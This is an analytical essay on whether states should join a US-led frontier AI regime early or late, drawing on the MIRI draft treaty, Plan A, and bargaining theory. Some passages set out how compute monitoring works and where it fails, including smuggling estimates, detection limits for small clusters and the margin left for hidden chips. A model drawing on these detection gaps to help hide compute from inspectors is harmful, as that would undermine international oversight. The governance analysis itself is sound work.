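# How states outside the United States decide whether to join a US-led frontier AI regime now or later

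## What states would be asked to join

A frontier AI regime would consist of agreed international rules on the most capable AI systems and the bodies that check compliance and enforce those rules. Researchers have been drafting such rules since at least 2023. The United States is the leader in the sense that it has the most capable AI programme. A follower is a state that is behind the United States but still trying to catch up, and any agreement depends most on one follower, China. If Washington offers a regime, every other government has to decide whether to sign while it is still behind, hold out for better terms, or refuse. That decision depends on what the rules would limit and who would control them.

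### Training runs, chips and thresholds

Companies build a large AI model in a training run, a computation in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time. Engineers usually measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Most proposals put few limits on inference, which is running the finished model for users.

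A run of this kind is hard to hide. One H100, an Nvidia chip often used as the unit for counting AI hardware, draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them draws as much as a small city. Satellites can detect its transmission lines, its substations and the large amount of heat it gives off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give these figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

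Inspectors could also start at the chip factories. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Even so, Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

A compute threshold turns this visibility into a rule. The parties pick a number of FLOP and require developers to report training runs above it, require approval for those runs, or ban them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the strictest version, a worldwide ban on development above an agreed level. Governments would rather limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas anyone who knows the number of chips, their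 speed and the hours they ran can calculate the total operations. On somewhat optimistic assumptions about how well the chips are used, sixteen H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 performs 10^24 in under three hours.

A fixed compute threshold becomes more permissive every year as algorithms improve. Improvements have historically cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that pace, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. Preventing this would require someone to lower the threshold or stop research on better algorithms, so a state that joins also accepts the authority of whoever can do that.

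### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty of fifteen articles in November 2025. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires prior approval and continuous monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Further training of models that predate the agreement has a lower limit of 10^23. These limits would constrain developers immediately, since by their count between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

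An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the regime. It would set policy, approve challenge inspections of suspected sites and appoint the head of a technical body that manages the details. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of the technical body could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other parties could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them, and any amendments it agreed on would take effect without a vote by the other parties.

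The same hierarchy applies to individual laboratories. A French or American company that wanted to train a model at 10^23 FLOP would have to disclose its code, give supervised access to its data and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The United States would therefore be giving China a veto over mid-sized training runs in California, which most people would not expect of an American-led order.

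A member must give up more than large training runs. Within 120 days, it must place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) in declared sites open to monitoring. It must also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on improving AI chips and how they are made. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan cedes the American lead.

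In return, a member gets some assurance that nobody else is racing, and it can keep using AI as it does now. Owners keep their chips and can continue running existing models on them under supervision. Sales of AI chips between members carry a presumption of approval, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment needs the council's consensus. A state outside the agreement faces a presumption of denial on both. These terms are meant to induce states to join. The agreement also contains a threat, since members may act against any state, whether or not it has joined, that is credibly working towards superintelligence. They would begin with sanctions and could go as far as cyber sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware.

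Leaving is harder than joining. A party must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it can face the same protective measures as any other outsider. The withdrawal clause alone makes the date of entry important, because entry is so hard to reverse.

Scher and colleagues do not think governments are ready to sign the treaty. They propose stages that begin with a joint US-Chinese declaration and some voluntary transparency, with the treaty coming only at the fourth stage. States that join early might therefore be joining a weak reporting scheme long before any ban.

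### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, would slow and steer AI development, whereas the MIRI draft would stop it. It is a year-by-year scenario that its authors offer as a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but a deal between the United States and China delays it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

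*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which formally tests pauses of this kind, gives the sequence as a deal in 2029, a pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040. Semafor describes the pause as lasting only a couple of years. A state that is behind in AI would care about the difference because it could catch up during the pause.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is the fullest short account of the mechanics, written by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text but is not one of its listed authors. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the conspicuous size of large data centres, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent. Those chips go to licensed sites where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. The project calculates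 that a hidden programme using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The post ranks this margin for cheating second among the reasons the plan does not extend the slowdown for many decades, behind the danger that the deal collapses and ahead of improvements in chips and algorithms, which would eventually let a few hidden machines train a dangerous model.

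Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models inside the monitored sites, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The two leading members lose the freedom to race and most of their secrecy. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the trained numbers that make up the model. Each side also gains the ability to destroy the other's computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so. In return, each gets verified limits on the rival's AI development and continued growth from AI systems short of superintelligence.

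Other countries join later and have much less say. Astral Codex Ten calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and receive data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The post says their membership is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI on its own. This fits poorly with the scenario's own call for a deal "between all major world powers", as Axios reported it.

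Plan A is much vaguer than the MIRI draft about who writes the rules. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes the scenario's one worked example, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators see no need for one. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees, on condition that the ban binds both countries. More generally, practices are banned everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers them unsafe. The essay objects that international agreements exist largely to replace this sort of contest with procedures, and that a government would hesitate to expose its economy to a rival without knowing how the two would settle disputes. The project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose, and that even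 a loose arrangement with full transparency would improve on the present. That may be true, but the objection is a serious one for a state deciding whether to join, because the rules would change as bargaining clout shifted and the state could not tell its future terms from the text.

### What "US-led" can mean

People use the phrase "US-led frontier AI regime" for arrangements that have little in common. In the most literal sense, the United States writes the rules, perhaps with a few close allies, and then opens them for signature. Other states can accept or refuse the text but have no part in writing it.

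Under joint leadership, the United States may make the first move, as it does in Plan A, but China holds an equal share of control. Both designs described here work this way. Scher and colleagues' design gives each country a veto, and Plan A relies on mutual inspection and a ceiling that neither side raises alone.

The states that depend on American chips and models also form a club in practice, though it has no founding document. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, American officials once used "American AI" to include countries that had accepted substantive commitments, but now use it to mean AI that runs on chips and models under US control. A White House adviser quoted there says the aim is for American models on American hardware to do as much of the world's AI work as possible. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners*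 (2025) found little in the administration's July 2025 strategy to reward allies. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as possible prototypes for later ones, but warns that China's progress in chips and cloud services may be reducing the opportunity. A club like this need not limit anyone's training runs. A state can drift into it one contract at a time, and the cost of switching suppliers keeps it there.

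I think timing matters even for China, which would be a founder and joint leader of the regime. A veto would let China block changes to the terms it signed, but it could not improve those terms without American consent. Under the MIRI draft, each country keeps the models it has already trained, so if China signed while behind, it would keep the weaker set. The draft also restricts research on advances in chip fabrication without settling whether matching a rival's existing process would count as an advance, which matters a great deal to a country trying to build its own chip industry.

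However, the same rules would also restrain the leader. Astral Codex Ten argues that this gives Beijing a reason to agree, because China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The argument works only while China is behind and believes that being behind is dangerous. The AI Futures Project conceded this in its reply to the critical essay, and added that Washington would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the gap between the two countries also affects what Washington would accept. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Whether an acceptable deal exists may therefore depend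 on when the two sides negotiate.

For all other states, timing matters because none of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft deals with accession, so a late entrant has no promise of the terms that earlier members received. Seats on the council are open to negotiation, and Scher and colleagues expect the outcome to reflect each state's bargaining position when talks begin. A country that controls part of the chip supply chain might do better by waiting, but one that only buys chips would lose access to them while it waited.

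### Joining now, joining later, staying out

Both designs are proposals. As of October 2026, no publicly known binding international agreement limited training runs. The United States and China hold a dialogue on AI. According to a Fudan University commentary on the two presidents' meeting in Beijing, the dialogue's value lay more in keeping contact going than in any immediate breakthrough. Domestic AI laws are different because foreign governments cannot sign them.

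Joining "now" therefore means joining when the first serious offer is made, whenever that is. A state that does so accepts the rules with whatever relative strength it has at the time, and takes on the limits from the start. In exchange, it may help shape the regime, although most states would have little influence under either design.

A state that joins later declines the first offer but intends to enter once the terms or its own position have improved. Neither design can begin without China, so a Chinese delay postpones the whole regime and leaves the United States free to keep building frontier AI. If Brazil or India waits, the regime can start anyway, and that country is subject to the chip controls in the meantime.

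A state that stays out has no plan to enter and relies on its outside option, which is whatever it can get without joining. How bad that option is depends heavily on the regime's design. A government outside an American supply club might carry on with Chinese chips and models, but it would have no such alternative supplier under the MIRI agreement, because China would be enforcing the embargo too.

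## Theory of lock-in and why weaker states accept a leader's rules

A state that expects to gain on the leader has a reason to wait, because it could probably get better terms later. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000), a study of how the winners of major wars rebuilt international order, presents this as a puzzle. If weaker countries believe that the dominant state will eventually decline, they might refuse to tie themselves down and hold out for a better deal. Yet after 1945 the countries of Western Europe joined one American-led institution after another while the United States was at the height of its power.

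G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, thinks the weaker states were right to accept the leader's rules, and his explanation is the best-known argument for joining early. Other scholars who studied similar behaviour concluded that the weaker states had little choice, or that the leader's power had already determined the terms.

### Ikenberry's institutional bargain

Ikenberry begins with a great war that destroys the old rules and leaves the winner with a sudden gain in power. The winner then has three options. It can dominate the other states, winning every dispute because it is stronger. It can withdraw and leave them to their disputes. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that the others accept, which requires convincing them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

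The third course appeals to the winner because its advantage in power will not last. In Jervis, Nau and Schweller's *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange of letters about the book, Henry Nau quotes Ikenberry as saying that the leading state is "sitting on a declining power base". Rules written at the peak of its power keep benefiting the state after it can no longer impose them. To get those rules, it gives up some of what it could take immediately. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint, meaning that a leading state accepts limits on its own power so that others will be willing to cooperate.

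Weaker states have to deal with a much more powerful state whether or not they join its institutions. Joint institutions give them some limits on how that state can act and a place to argue with it, which Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities". In exchange, they commit to an order that suits the leader. This may also explain why a weaker state would join early instead of waiting for better terms. Protection against a dominant state is most valuable when the power gap is widest. A state that waits for the gap to close gets better terms, but by then it needs the protection less, and it has gone without it in the meantime.

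Ikenberry describes the result as partly constitutional. In a country with a working constitution, losing an election is tolerable because the winner cannot use one victory to make its advantage permanent. International institutions can offer a weaker form of this protection if they limit what a state gains from being the most powerful.

The last step is lock-in, the persistence of rules after the balance of power that produced them has changed. Ikenberry attributes it to increasing returns, meaning that governments, officials and companies build their plans around existing rules, so replacing those rules becomes harder each year. In the 2002 exchange, Robert Jervis gives the example of the postwar trade agreement GATT, which increased trade by lowering tariffs. The increased trade built domestic support for more trade, which helped make the stronger World Trade Organization possible.

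How far such a bargain can go depends on the power gap between the leader and the other states, and on the kinds of government involved. A wider gap gives the leader more to offer and the others more to fear. Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other governments can. Outsiders can watch a democracy debate its policy and can find allies inside it, but they have much less evidence for judging a promise from a government that decides in secret.

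Ikenberry tests the argument on three settlements. In 1815 Britain led, but a proposed general security guarantee failed, mainly because the states involved could not make binding commitments. The most visible example was Tsar Alexander of Russia, whose foreign policy was highly personal and eccentric. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies, and Ikenberry believes a bargain was within reach. He blames its failure on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and conflicts among the allies. Only 1945 satisfied both conditions well. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the United Nations, NATO and the security treaty with Japan, while trying to keep itself as free as possible. One strong success in three cases is weak support for a general rule, and the failure in 1919 shows that a deal can collapse even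 under fairly good conditions.

An American offer on frontier AI would differ from all three cases because no war would have destroyed the old rules, and China, the follower whose signature matters most, is not a democracy. Ikenberry's second condition therefore counts against a deep bargain between Washington and Beijing, although it fits America's allies well.

His closest case to China is the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. They conceded sooner, and on terms better for the West, than they otherwise would have. So a nondemocratic rival can respond to restraint. But the Soviet Union was losing ground and had little to gain by waiting, while a follower that is catching up has much to gain. Glaser (2019) argues more broadly that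 the idea of a liberal international order directs attention to how members treat one another and neglects their relations with outside states, and China would be an outside state when the offer arrived.

### When joining leaves a state worse off

In Ikenberry's account, weaker states gain by joining, at least compared with facing an unrestrained leader. Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains how a state can join freely and still end up worse off.

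Suppose, for illustration, that a follower values the present situation, with no regime, at 10. If the leader and its partners set up a regime without it, the follower loses markets or technology and falls to 4. If it joins, it gets 7. It will join because 7 is better than 4, even though it ends up 3 worse off than with no regime. Refusing would not bring back the 10, because the leader removes the old status quo by going ahead. Nobody has to threaten the follower. The leader only needs to be able to profit from going ahead without it, an ability Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

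Gruber's main cases are the European Monetary System and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In his reading, Mexico sought a trade deal after the United States and Canada had made one and Mexico had lost its earlier position. A state that follows in this way still meets what economists call the participation condition, which requires that it gain more by joining than from its outside option. It meets the condition because its outside option got worse. Voluntary signatures, even many of them, are therefore poor evidence that a regime benefits the states that signed.

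The United States' go-it-alone power over AI would depend on which regime it offers. A club built on American chips and models works and makes money whether or not Brazil joins. A threat to cap training runs alone would not be very believable, because limiting American runs while China stayed out would give China time to catch up. Together, the United States and China would have enormous go-it-alone power over everyone else. A country that refused the MIRI draft would face the chip embargo, and refusing would not bring back the open market it had before.

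China has a version of the same problem. It could block a joint cap, but Washington could then keep building. China therefore cannot prevent a race by refusing, though it might prefer a world without one to either the regime or the race.

Stephen Krasner argued in a 1991 article, *Global Communications and National Power*, that there are usually several deals that would make everyone better off, and that the parties disagree about which to choose. Many scholars at the time treated cooperation mainly as a problem of cheating, in which the parties agree on what they want but may not stick to it. Suppose that the leader and the follower get 2 each with no agreement. One possible deal gives the leader 8 and the follower 3, and another gives the leader 5 and the follower 6. Both prefer either deal to no agreement, and power decides which deal they get.

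Krasner describes several ways a strong state can get weaker states to accept its rules. It can decide who takes part in the negotiation. It can move first, so that the others have to adjust. It can also change the payoffs by attaching rewards or punishments from another area. These all have counterparts in the MIRI draft, where two countries hold the initial council seats, their amendments take effect without a wider vote, and access to chips depends on membership.

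In Krasner's account, a weaker state that joins a regime is better off than before, though it knows it could have done better still. In Gruber's account, the weaker state would undo the regime if it could. A government deciding whether to sign needs to know which account fits its situation, because under Krasner's it is bargaining over its share of a gain, while under Gruber's it is limiting a loss that has already begun.

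### Whether institutions can bind the state that built them

Ikenberry's bargain fails if the leader does not really restrain itself, because the weaker states would have locked themselves in and received nothing dependable in return. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Schweller called Ikenberry's book a successful first step but doubted its central idea that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the World Trade Organization restrain a dominant state.

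Randall Schweller, whom Nau quotes, objects that Ikenberry's theory needs an institution that is both an instrument of strong states and independent of them. An instrument of strong states can bind weak ones, but an institution independent of strong states has no means of binding them. Schweller thinks the Western alliance held together after the Cold War because its members shared goals and values and trusted the United States not to be aggressive. In his view, the institutions lasted because these countries were already at peace. He also doubts that the United States was restrained at all, pointing out that it rushed to enlarge NATO and sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two wars in the Balkans.

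Nau objects that, by Ikenberry's own account, the gap in power and the type of state determine whether a constitutional order appears, so the institutions themselves look secondary.

Ikenberry did not write in the 2002 exchange, but he had already addressed realists in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) and again in the book. He pointed out that many of them had expected alliances like NATO to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone, and other countries to combine against American power, but neither had happened. This is an effective reply to anyone who predicted a return to rivalry, but less effective against Schweller, who accepts that the alliance lasted and disagrees about why. Ikenberry returned to the debate in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), after the Iraq War, China's rise and what he calls the first Trump administration's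 "radical assault" on the postwar order. He has conceded that his early claims about continuity after 1989 were too strong.

Jervis takes a middle position that is more useful for AI than either side's. He agrees with Schweller that an institution cannot stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules, but he thinks it can influence what those leaders want, and what is available to them, by the time they decide. His best example comes from inside national governments. Officers in Britain, Germany and the United States disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the wars, so the weapons were much less attractive to political leaders in the Second World War than they would have been if the armed forces had invested in them in the 1930s. Similarly, Jervis attributes much of Germany's lack of nuclear weapons to NATO, which met many of West Germany's needs for security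 and status by other means.

Schweller answered that such claims are very hard to disprove, since a defender can always say that there would have been more violations without the institution. As a test, he suggested that if habits and learning matter, states should break the rules less often over time, even as the leader declines. If they break the rules more often, then they had complied because of the leader's power.

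Neither Jervis nor Schweller would advise a follower considering an AI regime to rely on a treaty text in a crisis, and for the follower this agreement matters more than the difference between them. On Jervis's view, though, if a regime had kept the United States from building certain systems for ten years, an American president would have fewer options in the eleventh year, whatever that president thought of the treaty.

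### Restraint under a decisive strategic advantage

In Ikenberry's theory, the leader remains one state among others and will need allies and trading partners later, so it has one reason to treat them decently now. Advanced AI might remove that reason by giving the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to impose its preferred outcomes on all other states and keep doing so.

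Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether anyone would believe an American promise under those conditions. They doubt that such an advantage will prove possible, since it would require, among other things, making a nuclear retaliation tolerable. But a rival might fear it anyway and attack before it arrived. They therefore ask how the United States could show that it would not use the advantage to threaten another country's survival, which they call trampling. Their subject is preventive war and not treaty membership, but a follower that is asked to accept American leadership has the same worry. (In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), "restraint" has its older foreign-policy meaning of fewer military commitments abroad, which would not by itself reassure anyone about a future superiority.)

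Patell and Guest identify two difficulties, the first of which they call the power-shift problem. How the United States behaves today, while other countries can still hurt it, is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. Penalties that look heavy today may also look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The power-shift problem is an extreme form of what scholars call a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

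The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change after it makes a promise. In standard signalling models, each state has a fixed character, either restrained or aggressive, and the question is how it can reveal which. But governments change leaders and leaders change their minds, so even a sincere promise may come from people who will be out of office when it matters, or who will want different things once they have the power to dominate.

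A small game in the paper's appendix shows how hard these problems are to solve. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The leader first chooses a penalty, m, that it will suffer if it breaks its promise not to use its advantage. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If there is no war, the leader acquires its advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive leader would gain D by using it, where D is everything such a government could hope to win by dominating the world. The promise therefore holds only if m is at least as large as D. If it is, both kinds of leader make the promise and keep it, and the rival is safe without learning which kind it faced.

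Most ordinary signals fall far short of this. A leader can spend money now to show good faith, or commit itself to spending later, but an aggressive leader would do the same, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a war while it is still vulnerable. Penalties that depend on the leader's later behaviour are better. Public promises create such a penalty because breaking them damages a government's reputation, though a state with no remaining equals might not care about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would forfeit by attacking. It could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, while the host could seize or destroy them. The size of the deposit is a serious difficulty, because an amount that Congress would accept might be too small to deter a government expecting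 to dominate the world. That government might also take the chips back by force.

The type-shift problem adds a limit that penalties fixed in advance may be unable to remove. Suppose the rival believes there is a probability p that a restrained leader will turn aggressive and exploit its advantage. If the rival would lose L from this and c from war, it holds back from war only if p is no greater than c/L. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival holds back only if it puts the risk at 10 per cent or less.

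### American democracy as a guarantee

Ikenberry argues that American democracy made the country's postwar promises believable. Patell and Guest consider democratic institutions a weaker guarantee that the United States won't trample other states. They write that it is unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

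Congress has the formal power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it. The executive argued that its air strikes in Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" under the relevant law, and that its strikes in Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration took a similar view of its strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. Exceptions in the reporting rules for covert action might let the executive keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. A reform bill introduced in 2014, but never enacted, would have required the president to consult Congress before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and take less than a week.

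They suggest tightening all of this, appointing officials with a record of restraint, limiting the secrecy of AI weapons programmes, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. They expect no single measure to be enough but hope that several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, a rival might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons are close.

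Democracy also makes the type-shift problem worse in one respect. Elections replace the people who made the promise, on a schedule that every foreign government knows. America's allies after 1945 could accept this because they had influence in Washington between elections and the changes were usually modest. A rival has less influence and more to fear from a bad election result.

Recent US conduct has not helped make American assurances credible. The CSIS essay mentions a "series of overseas raids and threats of land grabs" in the first year of Trump's second term. Because of the power-shift problem, even spotless behaviour today would prove little about how the United States would act once it was superior. But a reputation for restraint does make assurances more credible, and an American offer would have to rely on that reputation. Beijing has its own doubts about American promises, and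 nothing in Ikenberry's theory suggests that it should trust Washington as Paris or Tokyo once did.

### Removing the option of domination

Patell and Guest distinguish signals, which make domination costly or reveal something about a government's intentions, from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make domination difficult or impossible. A rival that was certain such a guarantee was in place would not need to trust American intentions.

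This is hard to make certain. The United States might build AI systems that cannot or will not design decisive weapons, but developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably. A system that is good at ordinary research may also produce dangerous technology along the way, or help build a successor without the restriction. The rival would have to verify both that the systems it knows about are limited and that no others are hidden. More speculative devices, such as weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, have similar problems, and Patell and Guest admit that some of them are far from anything Washington would accept today.

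They deliberately leave out agreements that would stop anyone from gaining a decisive advantage, but most of the regimes proposed for frontier AI are of that kind. The MIRI draft would keep both countries below a ceiling, and Plan A would have them raise it together. A ceiling avoids the hardest part of the power-shift problem because the follower does not have to predict how a nearly omnipotent America would behave. The follower does have to believe that inspectors would catch a secret project in time. That is still a lot to believe, but it concerns chips and buildings, which inspectors can count, and Jervis's argument about weapons that nobody bothered to develop applies to it directly.

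Two American offers worded in equally friendly terms could therefore deserve opposite answers. A cautious follower would have little reason to treat a promise of good behavior as binding if Washington offered it alongside access to its AI but continued to race. An inspected limit on American training runs would give the follower a restraint that did not depend on who won the next election, at least until the United States left the agreement and rebuilt what it had given up.

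A rival is easier to reassure when it is uncertain about American power and intentions. In Patell and Guest's most difficult case, the rival is sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and would want to use it. A real government would probably doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, and that Washington would use it for conquest. It might also expect any advantage to be temporary, in which case American restraint has to last only until others catch up.

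Their game does not include these doubts, but they are easy to add to the earlier example. If the rival sees a one in four chance that the United States ever gains a decisive advantage, it can tolerate a 40 per cent chance that the United States would turn aggressive after gaining it, up from 10 per cent. Modest measures might then be enough to keep the rival from desperate action.

However, the same doubts weaken the case for signing. A government that does not expect anyone to dominate the world through AI has less reason to accept a regime whose main benefit is preventing that. It will look instead at how the regime affects its economy and its chances of catching up. American restraint may thus be most believable when China needs it least, and the conditions under which China both believes in that restraint and needs it may not overlap enough to produce an early agreement.

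### Who should join early, on each account

These works describe mechanisms but do not establish how often they operate. Ikenberry examines three postwar settlements closely, Gruber relies mainly on two regional arrangements, and Patell and Guest's game is purely theoretical. None of them justifies assigning a probability that China or India will sign, but they do make different predictions about which states would join first.

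On Ikenberry's account, the early members would be democracies that depend heavily on the United States and have some influence over it. They would fear American indifference much more than American domination, and they would sign while the American lead was wide, because a seat in the institution is worth most to them then. They would probably stay as the lead narrowed. A nondemocratic rival would join late or accept only shallow commitments, unless it believed it was falling further behind.

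Gruber's theory implies that the states hurt most by exclusion would join early. A country that imports all its advanced chips and has no second supplier would join even if it disliked the rules, and whether it was a democracy would matter little. It would also stay loyal only as long as the leader could do without it. If Chinese chips and models became a good substitute, the reluctant members Gruber describes would start asking for new terms or leave, whereas the members Ikenberry describes would mostly remain. Later evidence could test this difference.

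Krasner's argument implies that the first to join would be states that already like the leader's preferred deal and states too weak to get a better one. A country that controls an essential part of the supply chain would bargain before signing. So would one that expected its power to grow, as long as going without an agreement in the meantime did not harm it too much. Schweller would add that trust in American intentions matters more than the institution's design, so allies would again join first and China near the end.

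Patell and Guest make no prediction about membership, but their analysis suggests one reason China might depart from that order. A rival that distrusts Washington might sign early if it saw a decisive American advantage as a serious possibility and the agreement placed real, inspectable limits on American capabilities. Distrust of the United States would then be its reason for joining, which is nearly the reverse of Ikenberry's account of the Western allies.

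## Theory of bargaining and why a temporary lead affects when to sign

The gap between leader and follower will probably change in the few years after they sign an agreement, and whichever side has gained will then want better terms. Bargaining theorists have studied how expecting this change affects the negotiation. Much of their work concerns war, because two sides that go to war have usually missed a deal that would have left both better off.

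Fighting is costly, so two sides have more to divide if they settle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why governments that understand this might still fight. One is that each has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff. In 1904 Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had the better information, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. Governments could misjudge an AI lead for the same reason, since showing a rival what an unreleased model can do might help the rival copy it or prepare against it.

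The other reason is the commitment problem, which would remain even if both governments knew everything about each other. It more directly affects when to sign.

### Why a rising power cannot promise to keep today's terms

In Fearon's model, two states divide something valuable in every period. State A proposes a division, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is higher from the second period on than in the first.

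Suppose that each period's value is 1 and that both states count each period at nine tenths of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. A's chance of winning a war rises from 30 per cent in the first period to 60 per cent from the second, and a war would cost each side 2. By fighting now, B can expect (0.7 × 10) − 2 = 5. An agreement that gave B 60 per cent in every period would be worth 6 to B and 4 to A, and both would prefer it to war. But from the second period B could expect only (0.4 × 10) − 2 = 2 from fighting, so A could demand 80 per cent and B would give in. B foresees this and fights in the first period, because even if A let it have everything in that period, peace would be worth only 1 + (0.9 × 2) = 2.8 to B, less than the 5 it can expect from fighting now.

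More generally, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight on the next period. In Fearon's phrase, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept", so B may attack even if it expects no attack from A. Friendlier leaders would help less than one might hope, because even a government of reasonable people would press for more once it could get it.

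Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army, because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise moderation, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger, so there was little point in proposing it. Fearon does not think this problem caused the war by itself. The Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and their fear of its future strength made them more willing to gamble.

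Whether the two sides avoid war can depend on who makes the offers. Fearon lets A make take-it-or-leave-it demands, so A keeps everything that the two sides save by avoiding war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, looked instead at the most that a rising state could credibly promise. After the shift in the example, A could get 6 − 2 = 4 by force and won't accept less, but it can credibly promise B the other 6. If B also gets the whole of the first period, its total is 1 + (0.9 × 6) = 6.4, which is more than the 5 it expects from war. If each side lost only 0.5 by fighting, however, B could get 6.5 from war, and A could not credibly promise it more than 5.05. A rule that gave B a say over later terms might therefore keep the peace, but only if both sides would lose enough by fighting.

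Robert Powell puts this in a general form. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining side can each secure now by acting alone, M₁′ what the rising side will be able to secure next period, and V the total value at stake. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁′ − M₁ > V − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is the growth in the rising state's power over one period. The right side is the surplus, which is what the two states save by agreeing. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because two states can often absorb a large shift spread over many years by adjusting the terms as they go. M need not be military. Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and politicians who write clumsy laws to keep their successors from changing them.

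The same problem also arises when states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more. Powell discusses a later result of Fearon's that such bargaining stays peaceful as long as each small concession shifts power only a little. It can fail when a concession shifts power sharply, as giving up control of a mountain pass might.

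A state that gives up chips or chipmaking equipment has less to bargain with the next year, just as it would if it gave up territory. A regime that reduced both sides' clusters in small matching steps would cause fewer sudden shifts in bargaining power than one that took everything at once. By this reasoning, the exit clause is the harshest part of the MIRI draft, because a departing member loses its clusters all at once.

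### When the follower is catching up, and when the leader is pulling away

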